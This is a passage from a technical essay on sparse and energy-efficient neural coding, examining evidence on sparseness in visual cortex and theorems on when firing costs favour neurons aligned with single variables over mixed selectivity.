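Sparse firing might be a side effect of something else. If the cortex actively makes its code sparser, then sparseness should increase as an animal learns about the visual world. Pietro Berkes, Ben White and József Fiser tested this in a 2009 paper, *No evidence for active sparsification in the visual cortex*. They analysed V1 responses to natural films in ferrets of different ages and in rats that were awake or under different levels of anaesthesia.

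Both population and lifetime sparseness decreased as the ferrets gained visual experience. In the rats, both were higher under anaesthesia than when the animals were awake. By contrast, activity in Olshausen and Field's network became sparser as it learned from photographs.

This is a serious problem for the idea that the cortex makes its code as sparse as possible, but less of one for the full sparse coding model, which balances sparseness against accuracy. An older ferret may need more visual detail, and a smaller penalty on activity would then give it a denser code. Faster firing in older animals could also lower *S* in short time windows without any change in selectivity. But the full model can explain either an increase or a decrease in sparseness, so neither result gives it much support.

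The anaesthesia results also raise doubts about recordings from anaesthetised animals, including most of Yoshida and Ohki's. But when Yoshida and Ohki repeated their experiment in awake mice, they again found that a small number of neurons was enough to reconstruct an image.

In 2011, Ben Willmore, James Mazer and Jack Gallant compared three visual areas in macaques. Signals from the eye reach V1 first, then V2 and V4. Lifetime sparseness did not increase along this path, which it should have done if each stage made the code sparser. Firing rates during a demanding visual task were also higher than theoretical estimates based on the energy supply. The researchers concluded that the visual system doesn't simply maximise lifetime sparseness. They also pointed out that a neuron can have high lifetime sparseness however many spikes it fires.

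The responses in all three areas roughly followed an exponential distribution, with low firing rates common and high rates increasingly rare. Willmore and colleagues noted that we would expect this distribution if neurons conveyed as much information as possible at a limited average firing rate. Balasubramanian and colleagues derived the same shape for a noiseless code when energy use rises in proportion to firing.

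For an exponential distribution, the mean of the squares is twice the square of the mean, so *S* is about 0.5. This holds for any average rate, as long as the counting windows are long enough to contain many spikes, so a tighter energy budget would lower the rates without changing *S*. The third claim in the chain, that low firing rates mean sparse codes, is therefore true only in a weak sense. The energy argument predicts that strong responses are rare, but it doesn't predict the extreme sparseness that some recordings suggest.

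In 2019, Carsen Stringer and colleagues showed awake mice 2,800 natural images while using calcium imaging to record about 10,000 neurons at a time in V1. The variance along the *n*th principal component of the activity was roughly proportional to 1/*n*, so the second component had about half the variance of the first and the hundredth had about a hundredth.

A code without redundancy would spread the variance evenly across components. Stringer and colleagues proved that if the variance fell off much more slowly than it does in mouse V1, tiny changes in an image could cause large changes in the population's activity. So mouse V1 seems to retain some redundancy, which keeps its responses smooth. This is evidence against the idea that V1 removes as much redundancy as it can. The finding has little bearing on how many neurons are active, because rotating a population's activity can turn a sparse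 code into a dense one without changing the variance along each principal component.

In a 2015 review, Anton Spanne and Henrik Jörntell questioned whether very sparse coding would be useful. Their main objection was that it makes generalisation harder. If two similar smells activate entirely different cells, what an animal learns about one won't carry over to the other. They also argued that inhibitory neurons and silent synapses (connections that have no effect until learning strengthens them) can provide fast learning and a large memory without extreme sparseness.

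The insect results support part of this objection, because flies did worse with either too much or too little inhibition. *Functional architecture* suggests that changes in APL's activity could shift the balance between telling odours apart and generalising across them. If so, the best degree of sparseness depends on the task, and no single value of *S* would be right for the whole brain.

Recent recordings from monkeys add to the evidence for denser codes. In *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons*, Karantzas, Franke and colleagues (2026) recorded from 453 neurons in V1 and 394 in V4 while macaques looked at thousands of natural images. They trained a neural network to predict each neuron's responses and kept the 443 V1 neurons and 205 V4 neurons that the network predicted well. They then used the network to estimate these neurons' responses to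 1.2 million images.

The neurons ranged from very selective to broadly responsive, without a clear gap between the two. Many fired at a substantial rate even when the screen was grey. Some images raised such a neuron's firing rate and others lowered it, and the images that lowered it most shared features. The network's predictions of selectivity correlated only moderately with the measured values (0.54 in V1 and 0.66 in V4), but the real responses also covered the whole range.

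This is hard to reconcile with Tang and colleagues' account, in which almost every V1 neuron is silent or nearly so until its preferred pattern appears. Both groups could be right about the cells they recorded. Tang and colleagues imaged only layer 2, near the surface. Karantzas and colleagues inserted probes through the depth of the cortex, but these detect neurons by their spikes and so would have missed the quietest cells.

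On the revised estimate for rodents, a neuron with a baseline of 10 spikes per second uses about ten times as much energy on spikes as it and its glial cell need at rest. Based on energy use alone, we would expect few neurons with such a high baseline. Karantzas and colleagues suggest that a high baseline may have a benefit, because a neuron that can fire either more or less than its baseline can signal two features, which would otherwise take two neurons that can only increase their firing.

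## Why a cost on firing can align features with single neurons

A neuron with a high baseline uses energy on spikes even when its input stays the same, and the baseline it needs depends on which variables it represents. An energy cost can therefore influence tuning through the baseline, which it could not do in the on-off model of firing rates. But the cost doesn't always favour alignment, as we can see with just two neurons and two independent variables.

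### Two neurons under several costs

Call the variables *x*₁ and *x*₂, and let each average zero. In the aligned code, the neurons' activities are *x*₁ and *x*₂. In the rotated code they are

neuron 1: (*x*₁ − *x*₂)/√2  neuron 2: (*x*₁ + *x*₂)/√2

which is the same 45-degree turn as in the example of the moving spot. A linear reader does equally well with either code, so any reason to choose between them has to come from the cost of the activity.

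That cost depends on how the variables are distributed. A uniform variable takes all values between −1 and 1 equally often. A mostly-zero variable is 0 nine times in ten, and otherwise +1 or −1 with equal odds. The table also includes a Gaussian variable, which follows a bell curve and has the same variance as the uniform one.

It also matters whether activity can be negative, as it can in Olshausen and Field's network. In a nonnegative code like those in the table, each neuron adds the smallest baseline that keeps its activity at or above zero. The cost is either the sum of the squared activities (L2) or the sum of their absolute values (L1). For nonnegative activity, the L1 cost is proportional to the number of spikes.

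Average cost per input, worked here from these definitions:

| Activity | Cost | Variables | Aligned | Rotated | Cheaper code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | L2 | uniform | 0.67 | 0.67 | tie |
| Signed | L2 | mostly zero | 0.20 | 0.20 | tie |
| Signed | L1 | uniform | 1.00 | 0.94 | rotated |
| Signed | L1 | Gaussian | 0.92 | 0.92 | tie |
| Signed | L1 | mostly zero | 0.20 | 0.27 | aligned |
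| Nonnegative, with baseline | L2 | uniform | 2.67 | 4.67 | aligned |
| Nonnegative, with baseline | L1 | uniform | 2.00 | 2.83 | aligned |
| Nonnegative, with baseline | L2 | mostly zero | 2.20 | 4.20 | aligned |
| Nonnegative, with baseline | L1 | mostly zero | 2.00 | 2.83 | aligned |

For uniform variables with signed activity, the average size of *x*₁ is 0.5, so the two aligned neurons have a total L1 cost of 1. The average size of *x*₁ + *x*₂ is 2/3. Dividing by √2 gives an L1 cost of 0.47 for each rotated neuron and 0.94 for both.

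In the nonnegative codes, an aligned neuron needs a baseline of 1. A rotated neuron needs a baseline of √2, because without one its activity would fall to −√2 when both variables reach their extremes. A neuron's average squared activity is its variance plus the square of its baseline. For uniform variables, this is 1/3 + 1 for an aligned neuron and 1/3 + 2 for a rotated one.

### When a sparseness penalty favours mixing

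The L2 cost of signed activity is the squared length of the population vector. Rotation preserves this length, so the two codes have the same L2 cost whatever the variables are. Other activity costs generally differ between the codes, but the L1 rows show that either code can have the lower cost.

For a given variance, variables that are usually near zero and occasionally far from it have a lower average absolute value, or L1 cost, than variables that are usually some distance from zero. Adding independent variables together generally gives a distribution closer to a bell curve than theirs. Mixing therefore raises the L1 cost of mostly-zero variables and lowers the cost of uniform ones. Gaussian variables are the boundary case. *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* (2022) notes that rotation leaves their joint distribution unchanged. It follows that, if their variances are equal, rotation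 doesn't change any cost on signed activity.

The effect is clearest if each variable is always either +1 or −1. Both aligned neurons are then always active, for a total penalty of 2. In the rotated code, one neuron is silent when the variables agree and the other is silent when they differ. The active neuron has an activity of 1.41 or −1.41, so the total penalty is 1.41. A penalty on activity would select the rotated code over the aligned one because it is sparser, even though each rotated neuron has mixed selectivity.

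Now suppose each variable is nonzero only a fraction *q* of the time. On average, the aligned code has a cost of 2*q* and the rotated code has a cost of √2(2*q* − *q*²). The rotated code has the lower cost only if *q* is above 2 − √2, or about 59%. No rotation between 0 and 45 degrees has a lower cost than the better of these two codes.

The incentive to mix uniform variables is weak. Mixing two lowers the firing cost by 6%, and the reduction approaches 8% as more are mixed evenly. There is a much stronger incentive to align mostly-zero variables with single neurons, because mixing two raises the cost by 34% and mixing a large number evenly makes it about 2.5 times as high.

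Olshausen and Field trained their network on patches of photographs. An edge at a particular place and angle is absent from most patches, so a penalty on activity favours giving that edge its own neuron. If uniformly distributed causes had produced the images, the same penalty would have favoured neurons that mix those causes.

### Why a floor at zero favours alignment

In the nonnegative rows of the table, alignment wins for uniform variables too. Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues (2022), in *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints*, proved a general version of this result for the L2 cost. Their first theorem covers any number of neurons and independent variables. Each variable averages zero, has variance *σ*² and ranges from −*a* to *a*. The activity of neuron *j* is

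*zⱼ* = Σₖ *Mⱼₖxₖ* + *bⱼ*

where *Mⱼₖ* is how strongly the neuron responds to variable *k* and *bⱼ* is its baseline. No activity may be negative. The variances of all the neurons must add up to a fixed total *C*, because otherwise the cheapest population would be a silent one. The proof has four steps:

1. A neuron's average squared activity is its variance plus the square of its average activity. The variables average zero, so the average activity is just the baseline. The whole population therefore costs *C* + Σⱼ *bⱼ*².
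2. Because the variables are independent, they can all take their least favourable values at once. The weighted sum then falls to −*a* Σₖ |*Mⱼₖ*|, and the baseline has to be at least *a* Σₖ |*Mⱼₖ*| to compensate. A higher baseline only adds cost, so the best code uses exactly this one.
3. Squaring the baseline gives *a*² Σₖ *Mⱼₖ*², plus a cross term *a*² |*Mⱼₖ*||*Mⱼₗ*| for every ordered pair of different variables *k* and *l*.
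4. The neuron's variance is *σ*² Σₖ *Mⱼₖ*². Over the whole population, the squared terms therefore add up to (*a*²/*σ*²)*C*, which is the same for every allowed code.

The total is

energy = (1 + *a*²/*σ*²)*C* + *a*² Σⱼ Σₖ≠ₗ |*Mⱼₖ*||*Mⱼₗ*|

Only the second term depends on how the neurons divide up the variables. It is zero if every neuron responds to at most one variable and positive otherwise, so every code that minimizes the firing cost is aligned.

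The table's uniform variables have *a* = 1, *σ*² = 1/3 and *C* = 2/3. The first term is 2.67, which is the cost of the aligned code. In the rotated code each neuron has two coefficients of size 0.71, and the cross terms add 1 per neuron, for a total of 4.67. Turning the aligned code by *θ* degrees adds 2 sin 2*θ* for angles up to 45, so a turn of only 10 degrees adds 0.68, about a quarter of the aligned code's cost.

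Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024) reduce the argument to one comparison in *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*. Suppose a neuron that mixes two variables needs a baseline of *b*, and the two single-variable neurons that could replace it need *b*′ and *b*″. For uncorrelated variables in the simplest case, mixing uses less energy only if *b*² < *b*′² + *b*″². If both variables can reach their lowest values together, *b* = *b*′ + *b*″ and the inequality fails. Independent variables can always do this, but dependent ones sometimes can't, in which case mixing may use less energy.

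If the cost is linear in spikes, the cross term disappears, because a neuron's average activity equals its baseline, which is a plain sum over the variables. Dorrell and colleagues warn that under an L1 cost, splitting a mixed neuron into aligned ones is guaranteed only to match its cost, not to lower it. In the table, a rotated neuron has a baseline of 1.41. Splitting it gives two aligned neurons, each with a coefficient of 0.71 and a baseline of 0.71, which together fire as much as the original.

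The aligned code still has the lower cost in the table because the rotated one divides each variable between two neurons. Splitting both rotated neurons gives four aligned ones, two for each variable, with a total cost of 2.83. Merging each pair into one neuron with a coefficient of 1 lowers the total cost to 2, while preserving the variance and the size of the reader's weights. A linear cost therefore favours concentrating each variable in one neuron. The L2 cost penalises mixing variables in one neuron but not spreading one variable over several. As Whittington and colleagues note, four copies of a neuron at half the activity use exactly as much squared energy as the original.

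The first theorem has a gap, because a population could meet the variance requirement by representing a single variable and ignoring the others. It also assumes that the network receives the variables separately, whereas a brain receives mixtures of them. Whittington and colleagues addressed both problems with simulations and a second theorem.

### Networks with one constraint removed

The simplest simulation used a network with one hidden layer of 188 neurons. Its inputs were mixtures of six independent uniform variables, and it was trained to output a different set of mixtures. The training objective included penalties on negative activity, squared activity and squared connection weights. Without the penalty on weights, the network could shrink its activity almost to nothing and compensate with larger weights.

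They scored how much of a neuron's information about the six variables concerned just one of them, from 0 if every neuron was equally informative about all six to 1 if each was informative about only one. The neurons specialised when the network had all the constraints, but removing any one constraint left them informative about several variables. Linear autoencoders, which have to reproduce their own inputs, behaved the same way.

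Deep ReLU networks gave similar results. In one with five hidden layers, every layer aligned when the inputs were linear mixtures. When the researchers cubed the inputs, the early layers stayed mixed and only the later ones aligned. Whittington and colleagues suggest that the early layers have to undo the cubing, which requires neurons that aren't simple functions of one variable.

They then tested whether sparseness alone could explain the effect, since ReLU makes many neurons silent. Using the same data as in the simplest simulation, they penalised the absolute activities at a range of strengths. Neither these penalties nor a penalty on the absolute values of the connection weights aligned the neurons.

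Their explanation is geometric and fits the signed L1 row for uniform variables. Two independent uniform variables fill a square when plotted against each other. Points with equal L1 cost form a diamond, and the square fits best inside it after a 45-degree turn, so the penalty favours as much mixing as possible. Mostly-zero variables instead form a cross along the axes. Its arms already point to the corners of the diamond, so they need no turn.

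Whittington and colleagues also trained an autoencoder on six data points, one for each of six categories. This time the L1 penalty did align the neurons with the categories, as did the full set of constraints. Only one category can be present at a time, so each is absent from five of the six inputs. As in the earlier patch example, where only one neuron was active, rotating two of the neurons by 45 degrees raises the L1 penalty for either of their categories by 41%.

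They also proved that each neuron responds to at most one category when activity is nonnegative and has an L2 cost, and there is a fixed limit on the size of the readout weights. A readout can separate the categories with the smallest weights if their population vectors are at right angles. Two vectors with no negative entries can be at right angles only if no neuron is active in both.

Whittington and colleagues offer this as a possible explanation of concept cells, while noting that a sparseness penalty would also explain them. But the theorem predicts more selectivity than the recordings suggest. Waydo and colleagues estimate that a neuron in the medial temporal lobe may respond to dozens of the things a person can recognise. This estimate could be compatible with the theorem if the brain doesn't need a separate linear readout for each of them, since the theorem covers only the categories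 that a readout has to distinguish.

### The correction to the second theorem

The second theorem is closer to a real network. The neurons receive mixtures of the variables, and a linear reader has to reconstruct those mixtures exactly from the neurons' activity. Each variable enters the data along its own direction, at right angles to the others and with equal strength. This is approximately true of random mixtures if there are many measurements and few variables. In the published version, Whittington and colleagues concluded that the nonnegative code with the lowest L2 cost must be aligned and represent every variable.

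They later corrected the theorem after Jacob Zavatone-Veth spotted an error in the proof. They had assumed that exact reconstruction fully determines the neurons' activity. But when there are more neurons than variables, activity can change in ways that cancel out in the reader's sum. A nonlinear code can use this freedom to stay nonnegative without a baseline.

The corrected theorem explicitly requires each neuron's activity to be a linear function of the variables, plus a constant. It also fixes the sum of the reader's squared weights, which the published version only required to be finite. Under the looser condition, no code minimizes the energy used, because the network can always halve its activity and double the reader's weights.

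Their counterexample shows why the linearity assumption matters. Take two independent variables that are uniform between −1 and 1, and let *u* and *v* be the sum and the difference of the two, each divided by √2. Four neurons represent them in opposed pairs:

neuron 1: *u* if *u* is positive, otherwise 0  neuron 2: −*u* if *u* is negative, otherwise 0

Neurons 3 and 4 do the same for *v*. Subtracting neuron 2's activity from neuron 1's gives *u*, so a linear reader can recover both variables. Every neuron responds to both.

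At most one neuron in each pair is active at a time, so the squared activities add up to *u*² + *v*². This sum always equals *x*₁² + *x*₂², which averages 2/3. The lowest average a linear code can achieve is 4/3, twice as much.

The aligned linear code's cost is 4/3 here, rather than the 2.67 in the table, because this comparison gives both codes the same readout budget, meaning the same sum of squared readout weights. That sum is 4 for the opposed pairs but only 2 for the aligned code in the table. Raising it to 4 lets the aligned code's readout weights grow by a factor of √2. The neurons' activity can then shrink by the same factor, which halves the cost because the cost depends on squared activity.

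Whittington and colleagues also prove that no nonnegative code with this readout budget can have a cost below 2/3. An input and its opposite, such as (0.5, 0.2) and (−0.5, −0.2), must produce population vectors far enough apart for the readout to distinguish them. Separating two nonnegative vectors has the lowest cost when no neuron is active in both, and opposed pairs of neurons meet this condition for every input.

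The theorem about categories doesn't need the linearity assumption, because with a finite list of categories, any set of responses is a linear function of which category is present.

### Opposed pairs at other angles

Other codes have the same L2 cost, 2/3, as the mixed pairs in the counterexample. If we rotate *u* and *v* by any angle before splitting them, the squared activities still add up to *x*₁² + *x*₂², so the cost doesn't change. One of these rotations gives the aligned code, in which two neurons represent the positive and negative values of *x*₁ and the other two do the same for *x*₂. The counterexample therefore shows that nonnegativity and an L2 cost can fail to favor any rotation over another, not that mixing is better than alignment in general.

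With a cost linear in spikes, the cost of the pair for *u* is whichever of *u* and −*u* is positive, or |*u*|. The total for all four neurons is |*u*| + |*v*|. This is the L1 cost of signed activity, so the results match the signed rows of the table. The mixed pairs have a lower cost than the aligned pairs for uniform variables (0.94 against 1) and a higher cost for mostly-zero variables (0.27 against 0.20).

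If each variable is always +1 or −1, mixed pairs give each combination of values its own neuron. One neuron fires when both variables are +1, another when both are −1, and the other two each fire for one of the cases where the variables differ. The average cost is 1.41, compared with 2 for the aligned pairs. As in Barlow's example of two fibres, the neurons in the lower-cost code align with combinations rather than the original variables.

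This matters for the energy argument because the linear cost is more realistic for a brain than the squared one. Opposed pairs also need only half as many spikes as linear neurons with baselines when the variables are uniform, and a tenth as many when they are mostly zero. But they need twice as many cells, which increases the energy needed for upkeep. If real neurons work in such pairs, as the ON and OFF cells of the retina do, the floor at zero doesn't guarantee alignment. Whether alignment saves energy then depends on how often the variables are near zero.

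Whittington and Dorrell's argument for one variable per neuron, illustrated with two uniform variables, is therefore correct for linear neurons with baselines. For nonlinear neurons, representing the same two variables separately or mixed would have equal cost under an L2 penalty, and mixing would have the lower cost if cost were linear in spikes.

The correction also leaves some of the simulations without a theoretical explanation. The deep networks used ReLU and could have formed opposed pairs at any angle, yet their features aligned with single neurons. Whittington and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence for nonlinear codes is empirical. Something about how the networks learn may lead them to aligned solutions, but the theorem doesn't identify it.

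### Features that are present or absent

Many features can't take negative values. For example, a face can be absent from a picture, but it can't be present to a negative degree. The second neuron in an opposed pair may be unnecessary for such a feature.

Dorrell, Latham and Whittington (2026), in *Convex Efficient Coding*, worked out when one variable should have both ON and OFF neurons. They allowed any nonnegative code from which a linear reader, with a constant offset, could recover the variable. The cost was the squared activity plus a penalty on the reader's squared weights. For a variable *I* that is never negative, they found that ON neurons alone are best if

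probability that *I* is zero > (mean of *I*)²/(mean of *I*²)

If *I* is 1 when a feature is present and 0 otherwise, the right side is *q*, the fraction of inputs that contain the feature. The OFF neurons should then disappear if more than half of the inputs lack the feature. An OFF neuron for a rare feature would be active almost all the time.

Rotating features of this kind can require negative firing rates, a problem that didn't arise with the opposed pairs. *Blind nonnegative source separation using biological neural networks* (Pehlevan, Mohan and Chklovskii, 2017) reviews a theorem that Plumbley proved in 2002 about independent variables that are never negative and have equal variances. The variables must also be "well grounded", which *Biologically plausible single-layer networks for nonnegative independent component analysis* (Lipshutz, Pehlevan and Chklovskii, 2020) defines as having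 some chance of coming arbitrarily close to zero. Under these conditions, any rotation that does more than relabel the neurons produces a negative activity for some input. A population that had to use these activities directly as firing rates could therefore only use the aligned code, whatever its energy use.

A real population could avoid negative activities by adding a baseline or splitting a neuron in two, but it would pay for either. Take two independent features that are each present in one input out of ten. The aligned code has a cost of 0.20 by either measure. After a 45-degree turn, the neuron for the sum of the features is never negative, but the neuron for their difference is. These are the costs of fixing it, again worked here:

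| Code | L2 cost | L1 cost | Sum of squared readout weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned, two neurons | 0.20 | 0.20 | 2 |
| Rotated, with a baseline | 0.70 | 0.85 | 2 |
| Rotated, with an opposed pair for the difference | 0.20 | 0.27 | 3 |

The opposed pair matches the aligned code on squared activity only because its reader has a larger weight budget. If the aligned code's reader could also use weights with a sum of 3, its squared cost would fall to 0.13, and the aligned code would do better under both costs for these features. This is the most favourable case for the fourth claim in the chain, that sparse codes align features with single neurons. It depends on the features being rare and one-sided as well as on the cost of firing.

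*Convex Efficient Coding* extends the idea behind Plumbley's theorem to neurons with any tuning, whether or not the variables are independent. If the neurons' responses are different enough from one another, every rotation other than a relabelling makes some firing rate negative. In one example, two cells resembling place cells are each tuned to a position along a line. Their tuning curves are the only ones possible for that population geometry when the preferred positions are well separated, but if the curves overlap too much, a rotation gives two differently shaped curves that are also nonnegative.

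This result partly justifies studying single neurons, but it compares only codes with the same dot products between their population vectors. The aligned and mixed opposed pairs have different dot products, so the result doesn't favor either one. An experimenter could find that a population's tuning curves are unique in this sense even though a different code would have used the same amount of energy.

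### Comparing mouse neurons with their rotations

Bordelon and Pehlevan (2022) made the same comparison with recordings from mouse V1 in *Population codes enable learning from few examples by shaping inductive bias*. They randomly rotated the population's responses around the neurons' spontaneous firing rates, then added the baselines that kept all the rates nonnegative with the fewest spikes. A linear reader could learn equally well from the original and rotated codes. They measured the cost as total activity, which is linear in spikes, and used calcium signals as a proxy for spikes.

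The real code used much less activity than the random rotations. This held for striped gratings and for natural images, for groups of neurons of different sizes, and in a separate set of electrode recordings. The real neurons also had higher lifetime sparseness. When Bordelon and Pehlevan searched for the rotation with the least activity, they found a code that used even less than the real one.

Representing activity along the neuron axes in V1 takes unusually little energy, though some other axes would take less. This is good evidence that the neuron axes form a privileged basis, but weaker evidence that each neuron represents one feature, because the test doesn't specify any features. If most neurons are silent most of the time, a random rotation spreads each burst of activity over many neurons and requires them all to have baseline firing rates. A sparse code would therefore pass the test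 even if each neuron responded to an arbitrary mix of pictures.

The test also lets the rotated codes stay nonnegative only by adding baselines. A nonlinear code can avoid most of the firing cost of those baselines, as the opposed pairs showed. Letting the rotated populations split their neurons into ON and OFF cells would be a harder test for the real code, and the result would depend less on the firing cost of a baseline.

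## When neurons should mix variables, and what recordings show

Most of the results in favour of alignment so far assume independent variables, which are rare in an animal's life. Ripe fruit tends to be red and soft, and food tends to turn up in the same few places. Dorrell and colleagues, who reduced the argument to a comparison of baselines, also worked out which kinds of dependence favour mixing. A mixed neuron needs a high baseline only if its variables can take their least favourable values at once.

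### Missing corners

Let two variables *e*₁ and *e*₂ fall anywhere in the diamond |*e*₁| + |*e*₂| ≤ 1 with equal probability. Each variable still runs from −1 to 1, and the two are uncorrelated. But they aren't independent, because when one is at an extreme the other must be zero.

An aligned neuron needs a baseline of 1, just as it did for independent variables. The rotated neuron for (*e*₁ + *e*₂)/√2 never falls below −0.71, so a baseline of 0.71 is enough, and the same goes for the neuron for the difference. In both codes the variances add up to 1/3. Under the squared (L2) cost, the totals are

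aligned: 1/3 + 1² + 1² = 2.33  rotated: 1/3 + 0.71² + 0.71² = 1.33

For independent uniform variables, which fill a square, the same turn raised the cost from 2.67 to 4.67. The difference comes from the corners of the square, where both variables are extreme. If we cut the corners off gradually, the two codes break even when the square has become a regular octagon:

| Region the data fill | Share of the square removed | Aligned | Rotated by 45 degrees |
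|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 0% | 2.67 | 4.67 |
| Regular octagon | 17% | 2.53 | 2.53 |
| Diamond | 50% | 2.33 | 1.33 |

A cost linear in spikes also makes the two codes break even at the octagon.

Dorrell and colleagues proved a general version for linear neurons with baselines and an L2 cost. Measure each variable from its average, flip its sign if necessary so that its low end is the nearer one, and call the distance to that end *m*₁ or *m*₂. For uncorrelated variables, draw the ellipse

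(*e*₁/*m*₁)² + (*e*₂/*m*₂)² = 1

The best code is aligned exactly when this ellipse lies within the smallest shape without dents that contains every data point. In the example, the ellipse is a circle of radius 1. It fits inside the square, touches the sides of the octagon and sticks out of the diamond.

Correlation between the variables tilts the ellipse. If they tend to rise and fall together, a neuron that subtracts one from the other has a small variance and so uses little energy. The ellipse then stretches towards the corners where one variable is high and the other low, and the data must extend further into those corners for neurons aligned with single variables to use the least energy. Variables that can reach every combination of their extremes always meet this condition, however strongly they otherwise depend on each other.

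Whether the best code aligns variables with single neurons or mixes them depends on which combinations of values ever occur, and hardly at all on how often they occur. Dorrell and colleagues built a dataset in which removing a single point changed the best code from aligned to mixed. The code is this sensitive because they required the variables to be perfectly recoverable from it. When they allowed some error, very rare points no longer affected the network's code.

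Whether mixing two periodic signals saves energy can depend on the ratio of their frequencies. Because cos 2*t* = 2(cos *t*)² − 1, cos 2*t* reaches its minimum only when cos *t* is zero. A neuron that adds these two waves needs a baseline of 1.125, whose square is 1.27. Two separate neurons need baselines of 1 each, whose squares add up to 2, so mixing saves energy. If one frequency were an irrational multiple of the other, the waves would come arbitrarily close to every combination of values. The mixed neuron would then need a baseline of 2, whose square is 4, so mixing would use more energy than keeping the signals separate.

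Whether neurons should mix variables also depends on how the variables enter the data. In *Convex Efficient Coding*, Dorrell and colleagues dropped the earlier requirement that they enter along directions at right angles to each other. When two directions partly overlap, the penalty on connection weights favours overlapping neural responses too. This can make mixing optimal for data for which neurons would otherwise each align with a single variable. It can also make alignment optimal, if it offsets an energy saving from mixing. An experimenter would therefore need to know both the range of the variables and the form in which an area receives them before predicting how its cells should be tuned.

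### Tests in trained networks

The theorem covers linear neurons, so Dorrell and colleagues trained nonlinear networks to see whether the same rule predicted their tuning. One network received an image with a single lit pixel and was trained to output which of nine regions the pixel was in and which of nine positions it occupied within that region. The hidden neurons' activity was nonnegative, and training penalized both activity and weights.

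When the two answers were independent, each hidden neuron specialised in one of them. Removing combinations from the corners of the 9 × 9 grid made the neurons increasingly mixed, but removing the diagonal did not, even though it was in other ways a more drastic change. For the same mutual information between the two answers, cutting corners also caused more mixing than correlations that left the corners in place.

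Recurrent networks, which feed their activity back into themselves at each time step, gave similar results. In one test, making the corner combinations rarer weakened the specialisation, but more slowly than removing them did.

The pattern also appeared in an image-compression network that had no floor at zero but restricted each unit to a small set of values and penalised large weights. So corners can matter under constraints other than the energy cost of firing. Any constraint that penalises a single unit for covering a wide range seems to produce something similar.

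### Grid cells and rewards

In 2019, two groups published recordings of grid cells in the entorhinal cortex, a region next to the hippocampus, from animals collecting rewards. Charlotte Boccara and colleagues found that the cells' firing fields shifted towards the rewarded places, so the cells carried information about both position and reward. William Butler, Kiah Hardcastle and Lisa Giocomo found that rewards rotated the grid pattern but left it purely spatial.

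Whittington and colleagues had noticed that Boccara's group kept the possible reward sites fixed for a whole day, while Butler's alternated between fixed sites and periods when rewards appeared at random. But reward and position weren't independent in either experiment, so a theory based on independence couldn't distinguish the experiments. The range condition can, because every combination of position and reward was possible in Butler's experiment, while some never occurred in Boccara's.

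Dorrell and colleagues tested this account in simulation, without reanalysing the recordings. They trained linear recurrent networks to track their own position and their displacement from a reward. In some rooms the reward was at one of two fixed sites, and in the others it could be anywhere. The networks used separate neurons for position and reward as long as some rooms had random rewards. When every room had fixed sites, neurons mixed the two variables.

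The account fits both experiments, but it was made to explain results already known. It also doesn't specify which experiences count. Boccara's group fixed the reward sites only within a day, so over a longer period an animal could have met many more combinations. The theory works only if the cells adapt to the current day's layout and not to earlier ones, but nothing in it sets that time scale. Recording from the same cells while gradually phasing out the random rewards would be a more demanding test.

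Some apparent mixing may be an artefact of which variables experimenters measure. Dorrell and colleagues trained a network to track three objects whose positions were correlated but could occur in any combination. Each neuron represented one object. An experimenter who knew of only two objects would find that neurons representing the third seemed to respond to both, because its position correlates with theirs. The researchers suspect that this affects some reports of mixed selectivity in the entorhinal cortex, though they accept that other cells there, such as those tuned to both position and velocity, really are mixed.

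### When the tuning curves are the only ones possible

The range condition predicts tuning from the variables. *Convex Efficient Coding* also gives a condition on the population's tuning curves themselves. If they differ enough from one another, they are unique up to relabelling the neurons.

The tuning of two neurons is unique only if each neuron sometimes fires while the other is silent. Suppose one input produces the rates (10, 0) and another produces (0, 10). Rotating the code by 10 degrees turns the second pair into (−1.7, 9.8), which is impossible because firing rates can't be negative. Rotating it the other way gives the first pair a negative rate. If the two inputs instead produce (10, 4) and (4, 10), a rotation of 20 degrees gives (8.0, 7.2) and (0.3, 10.8), which are valid firing rates with quite different tuning.

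For larger populations, the condition again involves an ellipse, now centred on the average response and just touching zero along every neuron's axis. The tuning curves are unique if the outline of the responses encloses at least one such ellipse and touches it only along the axes. Dorrell and colleagues proved this condition sufficient, and they suspect but haven't shown that it is also necessary.

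Sparse populations should often have unique tuning, since many of their neurons fire when most others are silent. If every neuron keeps some background firing whatever the input, the population's tuning can be rotated slightly, so it isn't unique. Whether a cell's tuning curve is unique therefore depends partly on whether its firing rate ever reaches zero, which calcium imaging measures poorly.

*Convex Efficient Coding* applies the condition to two model grid cells from different modules, which are groups of grid cells that share a lattice spacing. The two cells' tuning is unique unless the spatial frequency of one lattice is close to a whole-number multiple of the other's. In that case, a rotation gives two mixed cells with nonnegative rates. According to earlier theories of grid cells, spacings in whole-number ratios would also represent space less efficiently. That may be why real modules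 don't have such ratios and use separate sets of neurons.

### One channel or two

According to *Convex Efficient Coding*, a variable *I* needs no OFF neuron if the probability that it is zero exceeds (mean of *I*)²/(mean of *I*²).

Let the ON neuron respond to the amount by which *I* exceeds some split point *c*, and the OFF neuron to the amount by which it falls short. Once each neuron has its best gain, the combined cost of activity and readout weights is proportional to

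√(mean squared amount above *c*) + √(mean squared amount below *c*)

For a variable spread evenly between 0 and 1, only the ON neuron is active when *c* is 0, and the sum is 0.58. When *c* is 0.5, each neuron contributes 0.20 and the sum is 0.41, so splitting the variable saves 29%. Raising *c* slightly from 0 always lowers the ON neuron's term, in proportion to the mean of *I*, and raises the OFF neuron's term, in proportion to √P(*I* = 0). The threshold is the point where these two effects balance.

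If the variable is 1 for a fraction *q* of inputs and 0 otherwise, the sum is (1 − *c*)√*q* + *c*√(1 − *q*). This changes linearly with *c*, so the best split is always at *c* = 0 or *c* = 1. For a feature present in 10% of inputs, the sum is 0.32 with an ON neuron and 0.95 with an OFF neuron. The threshold gives the same result, since 0.9 is greater than 0.1. For a feature present in 90% of inputs, the OFF neuron is better. A yes-or-no feature therefore never needs both neurons, and the two tie only when it is present in exactly half of inputs.

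Graded features can need both an ON and an OFF neuron. If the variable is zero some of the time and otherwise spread evenly between 0 and 1, the OFF neuron disappears once the variable is zero in more than three sevenths of inputs. Dorrell and colleagues propose that this is why the retina, whose signals are dense, splits brightness into ON and OFF cells, while sparse codes in the cortex usually don't split their variables.

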